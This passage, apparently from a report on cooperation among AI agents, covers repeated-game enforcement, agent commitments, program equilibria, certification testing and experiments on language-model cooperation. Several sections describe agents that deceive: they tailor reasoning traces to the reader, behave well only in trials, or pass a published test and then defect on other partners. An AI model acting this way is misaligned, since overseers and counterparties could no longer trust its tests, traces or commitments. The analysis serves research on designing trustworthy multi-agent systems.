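This result shows that owners do not always pick the most selfish agent available. But the experimenters wrote all five agents, and none of them had a special rule for the last round. A company that builds its own agent can add one. It can also replace the agent between games, or during one, so its choice of agent commits it to much less.

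### What it would take to enforce an agreement

The two designers could agree to release only plain tit-for-tat, but each would gain 2 points by breaking the agreement, so it needs enforcement, which repeated business might provide. The designers' game has the same thresholds as the one-round game it resembles. If each designer responds to a breach by releasing late defectors from then on, neither gains by breaking the agreement when the chance of another contract is at least 1/2. Large firms that trade constantly could well meet that condition, but a firm whose agent meets thousands of strangers once each probably could not, unless the strangers share what they learn.

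Brafman and Tennenholtz propose a different kind of enforcement, in which the original designer controls some reliable agents and programs them to punish anyone who breaks the rules, even when doing so leaves them worse off. Other designers know this in advance, so they gain nothing by breaking the rules and, in theory, the reliable agents never have to punish anyone.

Suppose agents meet at random for single rounds and punishers recognise a rule-breaker on sight. With the payoffs used here, a rule-breaker gets 5 from an ordinary cooperator and 1 from a punisher, while an agent that follows the rules gets 3. A rule-breaker therefore does worse than a rule-follower only if more than half the agents it meets are punishers, which is a lot for one designer to supply in an open system. The punishers must also be able to observe other agents' dealings or receive reports of them, because a rule-breaker's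 first victim may be someone else.

### What nine rounds of cooperation reveal

Enforcement is harder because designers cannot identify late defectors from their play before round ten. In the first nine rounds, a late defector responds exactly as plain tit-for-tat would, both to cooperation and to a defection meant as a test. If a designer initially thinks that half of all counterparties are late defectors and the rest play plain tit-for-tat, Bayes' rule leaves that estimate at one half after nine rounds, because both designs were certain to produce the same moves.

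A designer can learn more from records of earlier contracts, if they include the final rounds. A counterparty that has cooperated to the end of several ten-round contracts cannot be a late defector of this simple kind. But if those contracts were all small, it could still be an agent that defects in the last round only when the contract is worth more than some amount.

A designer could also pose as an ordinary customer and run a trial contract. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) predicts that agents will be unable to tell the laboratory from the real world for the foreseeable future, which would help with such trials. But an agent can behave differently in a trial without recognising it as one. If its rule is to cooperate on contracts under $1,000, it will cooperate in any trial below that amount, and the designer won't learn how it behaves on larger contracts.

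An accurate record also doesn't show why an agent cooperated. One seller's agent may deliver the last shipment out of fixed habit, and another because it expects the buyer to renew. Their records look the same until the buyer announces that it won't renew.

### From private beliefs to public commitments

A designer might have its agent ask the counterparty what it intends to do in round ten. In the 1990s, researchers tried to give such exchanges a precise meaning, because agents built by different organisations would need a common language. The Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents (FIPA) produced one of the main standards for such a language.

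In the version FIPA (2002) published, an agent that sends an *inform* message believes the statement in it, intends the receiver to believe it too, and does not think the receiver already knows whether it is true. The standard builds other messages out of this one. An agent that sends *agree* informs the receiver that it intends to carry out a requested action once a stated condition holds. A seller's agent that agrees to deliver the tenth shipment is therefore, by definition, reporting an intention, but a late defector could send the same message. In a footnote, FIPA concedes that an agent might not want to be sincere, for example to protect confidential information, and leaves such cases outside the standard's scope.

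This approach had already drawn strong objections. Wooldridge (1998), in *Verifiable Semantics for Agent Communication Languages*, looked for definitions that would let an independent observer tell whether an agent was following them. Singh criticised the existing languages on similar grounds that year. *Speech-Act Based Communication in Agent Programming* credits both with observing that, if messages get their meaning from mental states, one cannot in general tell whether a program that claims to follow the definitions really does.

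Outsiders cannot look inside the sender. Wooldridge (1999), in *Verifying that Agents Implement a Communication Language*, stresses that even access to the program would not be enough. Nobody knew how to attribute beliefs and intentions of FIPA's kind to a program, so an inspector with the full code would not know what to look for.

Agents that run on language models raise the same two difficulties. The other company owns the model's weights, its standing instructions and its reasoning traces (the text it writes while working towards a decision). Even if that company agreed to share the traces, the agent or its designer could tailor them to the reader. Long before such models existed, McBurney and Parsons wrote in *Engineering Democracy in Open Agent Systems* that a sufficiently clever agent "can always simulate insincerely any required mental state".

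Singh's *A Social Semantics for Agent Communication Languages* proposes replacing the mental meaning of messages with a social one. When an agent promises something, it takes on a public commitment, and others can compare its later behaviour with that commitment. In Artikis and Pitt's version, a commitment has a debtor, a creditor, a condition that discharges it and a group that settles disputes. For the tenth shipment, the seller is the debtor, the buyer is the creditor, delivery by Friday is the condition and the marketplace is the group. Anyone with the messages and the delivery record can tell whether the seller kept the commitment, without knowing what the seller's agent believed.

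Commitments suit open systems for this reason, but they do not predict behaviour. The buyer finds out that the seller has broken the commitment when Friday passes without a delivery. Artikis and Pitt also found that the formal versions they surveyed had no way to handle broken commitments. Commitments alone also do not establish when the buyer has the power to start proceedings against the seller. A commitment restricts only the actions it mentions. An agent that has promised ten shipments can deliver all ten and still reason about the end of the contract, and it may then put less effort into anything the contract does not specify.

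McBurney and Parsons try to make insincerity harder by letting agents challenge one another's statements. An agent that states an intention may have to give reasons for it, and a liar has to invent consistent reasons that survive a sceptical listener's objections. They accept that this can never conclusively verify a mental state. The safeguard is probably weaker now than when they proposed it, because a language model can easily produce plausible reasons for almost anything. It may still catch an agent whose statements contradict one another.

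### Counterparties that change

Even a designer who learned exactly how a counterparty reasons could not rely on that knowledge for long. Planning is a general ability, and agents without it would be of little use. A purchasing agent has to know when a supply contract ends so that it can line up the next supplier, and from the same date it can work out which delivery is the last. A company cannot easily remove its agent's ability to exploit that date without also removing its ability to prepare for it.

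How the agent uses this ability depends partly on its owner. Willis and Leibo obtained both selfish and collective strategies from each of their models by varying the disposition. *An Economy of AI Agents* notes that companies can also fine-tune a commercial model, or train it further on their own data, which changes its behaviour. An owner who is short of money might tell an agent that has been generous for months to get as much as it can from every remaining deal. The counterparty would still see the same name and account.

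The underlying model can change too. *Choosing LLMs for Strategic Agent Interactions* defines a game in which each player has a portfolio of models and picks one each round after observing the current situation. A player could therefore use a reliably cooperative model for nine rounds and a more calculating one in the tenth. Studying the first model, however carefully, would teach a counterparty nothing about the second. A supplier's routine update can unintentionally have a similar effect.

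### What a platform can control

All of this assumes that nobody has authority over the two designers. A marketplace that hosts their agents can require a deposit, which is one of the most useful conditions of entry. Suppose the platform takes 3 points from an agent's deposit each time it defects. Defection then brings 2 instead of 5 against a cooperator, and −2 instead of 1 against a defector. Cooperation still brings 3 and 0, so it is better in both cases, including in round ten. However far ahead the agents look, they will choose to cooperate. The platform doesn't need to know how they reason, so the system remains open.

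The deposit works only if the platform can recognise a defection. The platform may struggle to tell a worthless parcel from a good one that the carrier damaged, or research done with little effort from research that failed despite a real attempt. If it cannot tell, it will either punish cooperators by mistake or let defectors keep their deposits.

A platform can also make some defections impossible, for example by holding both traders' goods until both parcels have arrived and passed inspection. Artikis and Pitt describe an electronic auction house in which programs stood between the traders and the market and blocked forbidden actions. They consider forced compliance "rarely desirable", because a rigid system may discourage agents from joining, and not always practical, because the blocking device may be faulty. Penalties leave members more freedom, but they require the platform to detect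 violations and collect what violators owe.

Another option is to hide the last round or end the interaction at random, so that backward induction has no known endpoint to start from. This protects both sides when the platform controls the ending. But a buyer who has privately decided to change suppliers next month knows which order will be the last, whatever the platform announces. The buyer's agent can refuse to pay for that order while the seller's agent still expects years of business.

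Requiring certified software goes further because it lets someone examine how agents decide. Wooldridge's 1999 paper shows what this might involve. It replaces belief with a definition of knowledge that refers only to program states. An agent knows a statement if the statement is true in every state of the whole system compatible with the agent's memory and its current position in its program. The paper's language includes a *commit* message, with which an agent guarantees that it will perform an action before some condition becomes true. An inspector who has the programs can then try to prove that the agent will do so in every possible run.

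If a late defector were written as ordinary code, an inspector would find the instruction to defect in round ten. An agent that consults a language model before every move may have no such instruction. With Willis and Leibo's method, people can inspect the model's strategy, in words and in code, before anyone uses it. The strategy then has to stay fixed during play, so the agent may respond badly to situations its strategy was not written to handle. If the agent could consult the model again during play, the inspection would no longer cover everything it might do.

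Certification also has to apply to the agent that joins, so the platform would need to check that the agent is running the approved program, examine each update and restrict the private instructions that owners can add. It could do this most reliably by running all the agents itself. The members would still be strangers to one another, but their workings would no longer be hidden from the platform. If the platform also dictated how every agent must decide, it would become the designer of all of them, and the system would no longer be open in Artikis and Pitt's sense.

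### Agents from the same supplier

Some of this control could exist without a platform if most companies built their agents on the same two or three models. A designer could then study those models and have a fair idea of how most counterparties would behave. The models' suppliers could also train them not to betray partners at the end of a relationship.

However, agents that share a model can still differ. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (2026) studied sellers that let language models set their prices and found that the base model and prompt alone did not determine the outcome, because sellers could deploy their agents in different ways. In one pairing, where neither agent could see the other's prices, one set a high price and the other, deployed differently, learned how far below that price it could profitably sell. Fine-tuning and private instructions add further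 differences.

Two similar agents may both defect, as two late defectors do when they get 28 points each. If they cooperate, it may be at other people's expense. *An Economy of AI Agents* raises the possibility that agents of one type will work better with their own kind, and that a supplier could sell agents that keep prices above the competitive level. Sellers using those agents would solve their social dilemma by charging their customers more.

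A supplier controls how other companies' agents reason only if it can shape that reasoning and prevent its customers from changing it. If it can do both, the system is closed among those customers as far as round ten is concerned, even though many companies own the agents. But a company that used another supplier's model could still enter with a late defector and earn 32 points from each of the customers' agents.

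## Formal designs for cooperating with agents one does not control

A company that cannot keep late defectors out of a system can still change its own agent, or the terms on which it trades, so that defectors gain less or do less harm. Game theorists and computer scientists have worked out several ways to do this. These methods differ mostly in what they require of the counterparty, from nothing to publishing its source code.

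### Changing the ending

A platform can remove the known last round of a ten-round game by letting the game continue with probability 0.9 after each round. The average length is still ten rounds, but one game in ten stops after the first round, about half are over by the seventh, and about 12% last more than 20.

After any round, the agents play nine more on average. Each agent earns 2 points less per round under mutual defection than under mutual cooperation, so an agent that betrays a grim-trigger counterparty gains 2 points immediately and loses an expected 18 later. Cooperation is therefore an equilibrium, and the continuation probability of 0.9 is well above the thresholds of 1/2 for grim trigger and 2/3 for tit-for-tat.

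That margin also protects deals of unequal size. If one deal is worth *m* times the usual amount, defecting on it gains 2*m* points and still loses 18, so defecting yields a net gain only when the deal is more than nine times the usual size.

As in any open-ended game, this makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it. In *Foundations of Cooperative AI*, Conitzer and Oesterheld (2023) also worry that often only a small change in conditions separates full cooperation from none. In a model by Moon and Conitzer, players on a social network pass on news of defections, which strengthens the incentive to cooperate. As the researchers gradually changed the parameters, the largest group that could sustain cooperation abruptly went from all the players to none.

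A relationship can also end for reasons other than the platform's draw. Suppose a buyer's agent knows that its company will drop the seller with probability *q* after each round. The agent's own continuation probability is then 0.9(1 − *q*). Cooperating with a grim-trigger seller remains worthwhile as long as *q* is at most 4/9, or about 44%, and with a tit-for-tat seller as long as *q* is at most about 26%. Mild doubt about the future therefore doesn't give the agent a reason to defect, but a firm private decision to leave does.

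Agents can also infer that their interaction is about to end from a nearly spent budget, a product about to be discontinued or orders that keep shrinking. If only one side notices, it can exploit the other once. If both sides see the same clue and know that they both see it, backward induction can start again. In theory, a fixed cap on the number of rounds has the same effect, even if the cap is 50 and fewer than 1% of games would reach it.

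### Reasoning over types

A designer who does not control the ending can have the agent estimate what type of counterparty it has met. The agent starts with a list of types and a probability for each. After every move, it applies Bayes' rule, multiplying each type's probability by the chance that this type would have made that move, then rescaling the results so that they add up to 1. Suppose the agent considers three types, and the counterparty cooperates in round one.

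| Type | Probability before | Chance of cooperating | Product | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Tit-for-tat** | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.83 |
| **Constant defector** | 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Coin-flipper** | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.17 |

If the agent also cooperated in round one and the counterparty cooperates again in round two, the probability of tit-for-tat rises to 0.91.

The agent still has to decide how confident it must be before it cooperates. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) describes such a rule for a single-round game. Its program receives probabilities for the programs that its counterparty might be running, works out which of these it would cooperate with, and cooperates if their combined probability reaches a chosen level, called the caution parameter. In a repeated game, too much caution is self-defeating.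 With the parameter at 0.9, the agent in the table would defect in round two, because 0.83 is too low, and the reciprocator it was about to trust would retaliate.

The serious failure occurs when the real counterparty is not on the list. Suppose it cooperates for five rounds and then defects for good. After five rounds, the agent is 99% sure that it faces tit-for-tat. The defection in round six rules that out, since tit-for-tat never defects on a partner that has always cooperated. The agent then becomes certain that it faces a coin-flipper, which is also wrong. Bayes' rule divides all the probability among the listed types, so the agent cannot conclude that none of them is correct. Duclaux and colleagues note a similar weakness in their own program. The version that reads its counterparty's code cannot be exploited, but the version that relies on probabilities can be if the counterparty's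 program is not among those it considers.

Protection against a bad list has to come from the payoffs. An agent that always defects gets at least 1 point a round from any counterparty. Relative to that minimum, cooperating with a defector loses 1 point and mutual cooperation gains 2. The designer can give the agent an account that starts at 1 point, gains 2 for each round of mutual cooperation and loses 1 for each unreturned cooperation. The agent may use its beliefs to choose a move while the account holds at least 1 point, and must otherwise defect. Since the account never falls below zero, the agent earns at least *n* − 1 points in *n* rounds, even if every type on its list is wrong. Against the counterparty that turned in round six, an agent that defected from round seven on would finish ten rounds with 19 points.

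This limits the loss compared with constant defection, but not compared with the best the agent could have done. No rule can limit the latter loss for every possible counterparty. One counterparty might cooperate forever if the agent's first move is to cooperate and otherwise defect forever, while another does the reverse. The agent cannot tell them apart before it moves, and either first move permanently loses the cooperation of one of them. The second would be a strange design, but nobody can rule it out in an open system.

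### Controlling some of the agents

A designer who controls some of the agents in a shared system can use them to influence the rest. Brafman and Tennenholtz model the uncontrolled agents either as agents that maximise their expected payoff or as learners that repeat whatever has worked.

For calculating agents, Brafman and Tennenholtz propose the punishers described earlier. The number of punishers needed depends on the payoffs. In their example, mutual cooperation pays 2, exploiting a cooperator pays 10 and mutual defection pays −5. Compared with cooperating, a rule-breaker gains 8 points by meeting an ordinary law-abiding agent and loses 7 by meeting a punisher, so punishers must outnumber ordinary law-abiding agents by more than 8 to 7. Harsher punishment reduces the number needed. To find the harshest punishment available, they treat each encounter as a game in which the punisher aims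 only to minimize the other agent's payoff. In the prisoner's dilemma, the punisher does this by defecting.

The number of punishers needed also depends on the rule being enforced. They change the example so that mutual cooperation gives each agent 0. A rule under which one agent gains 10 and the other loses 10 now has the same total, and is fair on average if agents take each role equally often. It also leaves much less to gain by cheating. Over the two roles combined, a cheater can collect at most 5 points from law-abiding partners, compared with 20 under a rule of mutual cooperation. A designer choosing among equally efficient rules can therefore use fewer punishers by picking the one that leaves the least to gain by cheating.

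Punishers deter only agents that know about them and can work out the consequences. Brafman and Tennenholtz also assume that rule-breakers act alone and that encounters go on without limit. A team of rule-breakers whose members preferred to deal with one another would meet fewer punishers.

An agent that learns only from experience will not respond to the threat of a punishment it has never experienced. For such agents, Brafman and Tennenholtz use the controlled agent as a teacher that tries to get the other agent to cooperate as often as possible, regardless of its own payoff. They simulated this with payoffs of 10 for mutual cooperation, 13 for exploiting, −13 for being exploited and −6 for mutual defection.

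Their simplest learner keeps a score for each action. After every round, it moves the score of the action it just took a tenth of the way towards the payoff it received, and it usually picks the action with the higher score. It does not see what the teacher did. A teacher who knows this procedure can track the learner's scores, so the researchers could compute a nearly optimal plan for teaching it. This plan brought cooperation close to 100% when the learner chose with little randomness. Two such learners playing each other reached about 80% cooperation at best.

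Tit-for-tat worked poorly for teaching this learner because it punishes a defection one round later, and the learner attributes the punishment to its action in that later round. If it has gone back to cooperating by then, it learns that cooperation brings a low reward.

A second learner remembered the previous round and gave weight to future payoffs, so it could connect a defection with the retaliation that followed. Teaching it with tit-for-tat produced almost 100% cooperation, as long as the learner kept experimenting with both actions. When it experimented very little, tit-for-tat did worse than using another learner of the same kind as the teacher. A longer memory gave the learner more situations to learn about, which slowed its learning.

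Brafman and Tennenholtz also devised a measure to predict when tit-for-tat would succeed. It is the payoff a learner can expect from cooperating, over this round and the next, minus the payoff it can expect from defecting. When the measure was negative, nearly all their learners cooperated less than 20% of the time. When it was above 8, most cooperated more than 65% of the time. Between those values, it predicted little. The standard game, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, has a value of 3.3 when the next round is given their usual weight of 0.9, so a designer would have to run the experiment to find out whether tit-for-tat succeeds.

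Teaching can become manipulation. In another simulation, two agents pushed a block for 10,000 rounds, and each preferred that the other do the hard pushing. Two learners without a teacher made 7,618 hard pushes between them. A teacher that always pushed gently could get at most 10,000, all from the student. A teacher that pushed gently until the student was in the habit of pushing hard, and then pushed hard too, got considerably more. By then the student would have done better to push gently, but it learned so slowly that it kept pushing hard.

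An agent that looks ahead would be less cooperative. It could work out that the teacher was now making a strong effort and leave the work to the teacher.

### Making one's own reasoning readable

Designers could agree to reveal their agents' reasoning. Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, studied a one-round prisoner's dilemma in which each player submits a program that can read the other player's program before choosing a move. If both players submit a program that cooperates with an exact copy of itself and defects against anything else, both get 3. A player who submits a different program meets defection and gets at most 1, so neither has a reason to change. Players can therefore cooperate without expecting future rounds, even if they know which round is the last.

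Tennenholtz proved a much more general result. In any game, suitable programs can sustain any outcome that independent strategies can produce, as long as each player gets at least the payoff the others could hold it down to. The programs all contain the same plan and the same penalty for any player whose program differs.

Comparing program text is a very fragile way to identify a cooperative partner. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) points out that two programs that cooperate only with exact copies of themselves will defect on each other if different authors wrote them with slight differences. Conitzer and Oesterheld give the example of two charitable funds, each with $10,000 left to spend. Both value a dollar spent against global warming at 2 units, and each values a dollar spent on cleaning its own town's streets at 3. Each fund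 gets 40,000 units if both give to the climate and 30,000 if both clean streets, but each does better by cleaning streets whatever the other does. AI systems that manage these funds may well contain different code for their different causes, so a test for identical code would fail even if both systems would otherwise cooperate.

Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, replace the comparison with a proof. Their program DUPOC, short for "defect unless proof of cooperation", searches all proofs up to a certain length for one that its counterparty will cooperate with it, and cooperates if it finds one. DUPOC can cooperate with a counterparty whose code is quite different from its own. Nobody can exploit it as long as its proof system proves only true statements.

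Two copies of DUPOC cooperate with each other if the permitted proofs are long enough, even though each cooperates only if it can first prove that the other will. When Critch and colleagues asked about 100 computer science students and staff what the two programs would do, around 95% guessed that both proof searches would fail and both programs would defect.

The explanation is a version of Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic. Let S be the statement that both programs cooperate. Anyone can prove from the code that if a short enough proof of S exists, both programs will find it and cooperate, which makes S true. By Löb's theorem, a system that can prove "if S is provable, then S is true" can also prove S. A proof of S therefore exists, and the programs find it and cooperate.

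The same logic makes two copies of CUPOD, or "cooperate unless proof of defection", defect on each other even though the program cooperates by default, because "both defect" is now the statement that becomes true if the programs can prove it. Critch and colleagues also conjectured that DUPOC would exploit CUPOD. CUPOD is DUPOC with "cooperate" and "defect" swapped, so the two should make opposite moves if their proof checker treats those words symmetrically, which it might not. Duclaux and colleagues settled the question by specifying a proof system in which swapping the two words turns any proof into another proof of the same length. The programs then have to make opposite moves, and since no program can exploit DUPOC, it defects while CUPOD cooperates. At the usual payoffs, DUPOC gets 5 points and CUPOD gets 0. Duclaux and colleagues checked the result in the proof language Lean.

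Searching through every possible proof in alphabetical order would take far too long, but Critch and colleagues observe that programs could try a known proof first and finish in a fraction of a second. A harder problem is that the counterparty's code must be clear enough to prove things about, which Cooper and colleagues doubt is feasible for a large neural network.

Simulating the counterparty's program avoids the need for proofs. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) describes a program that cooperates outright with a small probability ε and otherwise simulates the other program's response to it and copies the result. When two of these programs meet, each simulation may start another, but eventually one cooperates outright and the chain stops. Oesterheld compares the program to tit-for-tat, and the two match numerically. With ε at 0.1, the chain runs ten programs on average, just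 as a repeated game with a continuation probability of 0.9 lasts ten rounds on average. At payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, mutual cooperation is an equilibrium only if ε is at most 1/3, so the chain must continue with probability at least 2/3, which is also the threshold for tit-for-tat in the repeated game.

The method gets harder with more than two agents. A program that simulates two others, each of which simulates two more, starts a growing number of simulations that may never finish. Cooper and colleagues solve this by giving all the programs a shared sequence of random numbers, which fixes in advance how deep the simulations go. They also prove that, without such a sequence, programs that rely on simulation cannot reach every outcome that Tennenholtz's programs can.

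Agents can cooperate even when their designers choose different methods. Oesterheld (2022) proved in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* that, given suitable settings, the simulating program cooperates with DUPOC and with two other programs that use proofs. The program that looks for identical code cooperates with none of them.

*Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) proposes using language models to infer what a counterparty's program does, a rougher method than formal proof. To see how well models might do this, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, gave them the code of 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperates. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88% of the time with the strategies' names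 removed, and 84% after the researchers had scrambled almost every name in the code. Models were less accurate on programs that make random choices.

Current models probably read code better than those did. But average accuracy matters less when the other side chooses what to write, since a hostile designer needs only one program that the reader misreads. In a second experiment by Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, agents wrote a new program for each of ten matches after seeing their opponents' earlier programs. Agents instructed to deceive did not do much better than their opponents, which is mildly reassuring. However, all the agents ran on the same model, so none had the advantage of being a better programmer.

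Cooperation here depends on whether the displayed code actually makes the agent's decisions. Duclaux and colleagues prove that if both players can always change what their programs do without changing what the other observes, the game reverts to the ordinary game, where the only stable outcome in pure strategies is mutual defection. A company might publish a few dozen lines of code that pass each decision to a private language model. A reader could understand every line and still not know whether the agent will deliver the tenth shipment.

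### Certifying against published agents

*Compatibility and future-proof testing for multi-agent systems* (Li, Fiaschi and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to test agents while letting developers keep their designs secret. A regulator publishes a set of reference agents, called the seed, and each developer tests its own agent only against the seed. This is meant to ensure that all the agents that pass can operate together safely, even though they have never been tested with one another.

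Admitting every agent that is safe with the seed can produce an unsafe group. Li and colleagues show this with agents that are points in a plane, where a group is safe if no two points are more than a distance δ apart. If the seed is one point, every point within δ of it is safe with the seed, but two such points on opposite sides of the seed can be as much as 2δ apart, which makes them unsafe together.

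An agent is future-proof if it can join any safe group that contains the seed without making the group unsafe. With a single seed point, only the seed qualifies, because any other point has a possible partner on the far side of the seed that is close enough to the seed but too far from that point. Adding seed points helps, as a simpler version on a line shows. Suppose the maximum safe distance between two points is 10 metres.

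| Seed points at | Positions safe with the seed | Future-proof positions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −10 to 10 | 0 only |
| 0 and 6 | −4 to 10 | 0 to 6 |
| 0 and 10 | 0 to 10 | 0 to 10 |

Adding a seed point makes the basic safety check harder to pass. This excludes some of the difficult partners that a future-proof agent would otherwise have to cooperate with, so more agents qualify as future-proof. In the last row, every position that is safe with the seed is also future-proof, so the basic safety check is enough.

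Li and colleagues prove that, for agents of any kind, the future-proof set never shrinks when the regulator enlarges the seed. They treat each safe group that has no room for more members as a convention, like driving on the left or driving on the right. A future-proof agent fits every convention that the seed allows. Adding an agent to the seed rules out the conventions that have no place for that agent, which leaves fewer for a future-proof agent to fit.

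The choice of seed can matter more than its size. In a simulated warehouse, each robot design specified which nearby cells, if occupied by another robot, would make it stop. Of the 256 possible designs, only 38 could safely share the floor with copies of themselves, and the largest safe group contained five designs. When the seed was one particular design from that group, no other design was future-proof. Adding a second design from the group to the seed made only those two future-proof, but adding a different one instead made all five future-proof.

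The warehouse simulation reported only whether robots had collided or run out of time, so every robot that was safe with the seed produced the same clean record. Unless the seed allowed only one convention, a developer could not tell from the tests which of these robots were future-proof. Li and colleagues suggest recording the robots' full paths. In a second case, a line of braking cars, the outcome was the smallest gap between vehicles, which was enough to identify every future-proof car.

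The idea works surprisingly well for simple agents in the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose the seed is tit-for-tat and any defection within ten rounds counts as a failure. An agent that passes has cooperated in every round with a partner that did the same. Now suppose two agents that passed meet, and each follows a fixed rule that depends only on past moves. Both cooperate in round one, as they did in the test. In round two, each sees the same history it saw in the test, so it cooperates again, and this continues through round ten. An agent that cooperates until the last round and then defects fails the test.

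The argument fails if an agent can recognise whom it is dealing with. An agent that cooperates with the published tit-for-tat and defects on everyone else would pass the test, and an agent that runs on a language model could easily tell the difference. An agent may also draw on memories of other deals, or its owner may update it the day after the test. Li and colleagues add a problem that would arise even with honest developers. They assume a fixed range of possible agents, and some agents may stop being future-proof if inventors come up with new kinds. The regulator can respond by enlarging the seed, but Li and colleagues leave open how to choose it well.

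### What each design demands of the counterparty

| Design | What the counterparty has to do | What the design then offers |
|---|---|---|
| **Random ending** | Look ahead, and have no better forecast of the end | Cooperation is an equilibrium |
| **Reasoning over types** | Nothing | At least *n* − 1 points in *n* rounds |
| **Punishing rule-breakers** | Know about the punishers and calculate its own interest | Breaking the rules does not pay |
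| **Teaching** | Learn by a method that the teacher understands | High cooperation in some simulations |
| **Readable programs** | Reveal the code that really decides | Cooperation even in a single round |
| **Future-proof testing** | Pass the test and behave the same way afterwards | Safety with all other agents that pass |

Random endings and punishment work only if the counterparty looks ahead. An agent that considers only the current round will defect no matter how likely another round is or how many agents would punish it. These designs therefore depend on the same foresight that undermines cooperation over ten fixed rounds. Readable programs and future-proof testing do not need the counterparty to care about the future, but they require its owner to give up either secrecy or the freedom to change the agent at will. A company with a valuable model may be unwilling to give up either.

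Reasoning over types is the only one of these designs that a company can adopt by itself, but it guarantees barely more than constant defection does. The account that limits losses is still worth adding to any of the other designs, because it never interferes while the counterparty cooperates. It would not stop a counterparty from defecting in the tenth round, but that loss is tolerable for an agent that earned 27 points in the first nine.

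## Experiments comparing models from different developers in repeated games

Whether a language model defects in a known last round depends heavily on which model it is, and sometimes on which version.

Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, compared 25 models from seven developers across 38 games and 51,906 trials. Each trial was one complete play of a game, usually lasting ten rounds. The prompt explained the payoffs in words, listed every earlier move and stated the number of rounds. It labelled the options with neutral letters, such as J and F, so that a model could not simply react to the word "cooperate".

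The models played similarly in auctions and in games where players try to match each other's choices, but their cooperation rates differed widely. Across the ten games used to measure cooperation, GPT-5 Nano cooperated 1.5% of the time and Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 71.5% of the time. For comparison, Affonso cites an average cooperation rate of about 37% for people in one-round prisoner's dilemmas.

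Some of the ten games are clearer tests than others. In one version of the prisoner's dilemma, exploiting a cooperator earns 7 points instead of 5. Two agents that took turns exploiting each other would then average 3.5 points a round, more than the 3 they would get from steady cooperation.

A bigger problem is that the models faced different opponents. Sixteen models, mostly cheap ones, played each other, themselves and fixed rules such as tit-for-tat. The other nine, which Affonso calls frontier models, played only the fixed rules, with one trial for each combination of rule and game.

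Claude Haiku 4.5, one of the cheap models, cooperated 39.8% of the time. Affonso suggests that Anthropic's training makes its more capable models more cooperative. But Haiku's counterparties had cooperated in only 50% of the rounds it was responding to, compared with 72% for Opus 4.6. After a counterparty cooperated, Opus cooperated 93% of the time and Haiku 69%. After a defection, each cooperated about 5% of the time. If Opus had kept the same response rates but faced Haiku's counterparties, it would have cooperated about 49% of the time after the first round, against 37% for Haiku, which narrows the gap from more than 30 points to 12. This adjustment probably goes too far, since some of Opus's counterparties followed rules that reciprocate and cooperated because Opus did.

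### The tenth round

The table gives the share of games in which each model cooperated, by round, averaged over all its counterparties.

| | Round 1 | Round 9 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Claude Opus 4.6** | 100% | 55.6% | 56.9% |
| **Claude Sonnet 4.5** | 100% | 60.9% | 32.2% |
| **Gemini 3 Pro** | 86.9% | 54.1% | 0% |
| **GPT-4.1** | 89.7% | 47.1% | 1.5% |
| **GPT-5 Nano** | 2.4% | 1.3% | 0.5% |

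Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in more than 54% of games in each of the first nine rounds, but in none of its 61 tenth rounds. Affonso compares this to the model by Kreps and colleagues, in which a strategic agent imitates a reciprocator until late in the game. A simpler explanation is that cooperating for nine rounds and then defecting is the best reply to tit-for-tat, and Gemini 3 Pro played only against opponents that followed fixed rules and could not predict the last-round defection.

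Backward induction would also predict defection in round nine, but Gemini 3 Pro cooperated exactly as often in round nine as in round eight. It evidently took account of the fact that nobody can punish a defection in the last round, but did not apply the same logic to earlier rounds. Defecting earlier would have lost it points against tit-for-tat, so the experiment doesn't show what Gemini would do against a counterparty that was planning to defect too.

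Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated in the tenth and last round of 41 of its 72 games (57%). This average understates how often it cooperated with cooperative partners, because it includes games against strategies that always defect. The rate was nearly the same in round nine, so the model seems to have treated the last round like any other. According to Affonso, people typically cooperate only 10 to 20% of the time in a known last round.

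Affonso suggests that Opus may value cooperation for its own sake, because its written reasons mention fairness even in round ten, but allows that it may not be inclined to apply backward induction. The difference would matter to a designer who relied on Opus to cooperate, because a model that had overlooked that the relationship was ending might stop cooperating once someone pointed this out, while one that values cooperation should continue.

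GPT-5 Nano never cooperated in more than 2.7% of games in any round, so it had no cooperation to abandon.

These patterns are not specific to particular developers. GPT-4.1 stopped cooperating in the last round almost as completely as Gemini 3 Pro did. Claude Sonnet 4.5's cooperation rate fell by roughly half in that round, while that of its successor, Sonnet 4.6, stayed at 59%.

### From one version to the next

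Cooperation also changed greatly between generations. Among OpenAI's Mini models, it fell from 50.3% for GPT-4o Mini to 38.5% for GPT-4.1 Mini and 6.3% for GPT-5 Mini. (Affonso's headline figure, a 33-fold fall, uses the smaller GPT-5 Nano as its endpoint.) Among Google's Flash models, it rose from 8.3% for Gemini 2.0 to 28.5% for Gemini 2.5 and 56.8% for Gemini 3. These comparisons are fairer than the one between Haiku and Opus because all six models took part in the same set-up.

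Neither trend held for the larger models. GPT-5.3 cooperated 23.0% of the time and GPT-5.4 48.4%, while Gemini 3 Pro cooperated 56.2% of the time and Gemini 3.1 Pro only 35.7%. Chance is unlikely to explain either change, even though each model played only 56 to 90 of these games. A minor version update can therefore change how a counterparty behaves about as much as a switch to another developer's model.

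Affonso concludes that the developer is the best predictor of a model's cooperation. This holds for Anthropic's four frontier models, whose cooperation rates were all between 69.0% and 71.5%, but rates ranged from 1.5% to 53.7% among OpenAI's eight models and from 8.3% to 56.8% among Google's six. Affonso also compared the words that models used in their reasoning, and found similarity within developers only because Anthropic's models resembled one another. A designer who knows only that a counterparty runs on a Google or OpenAI model can predict little about how much it will cooperate.

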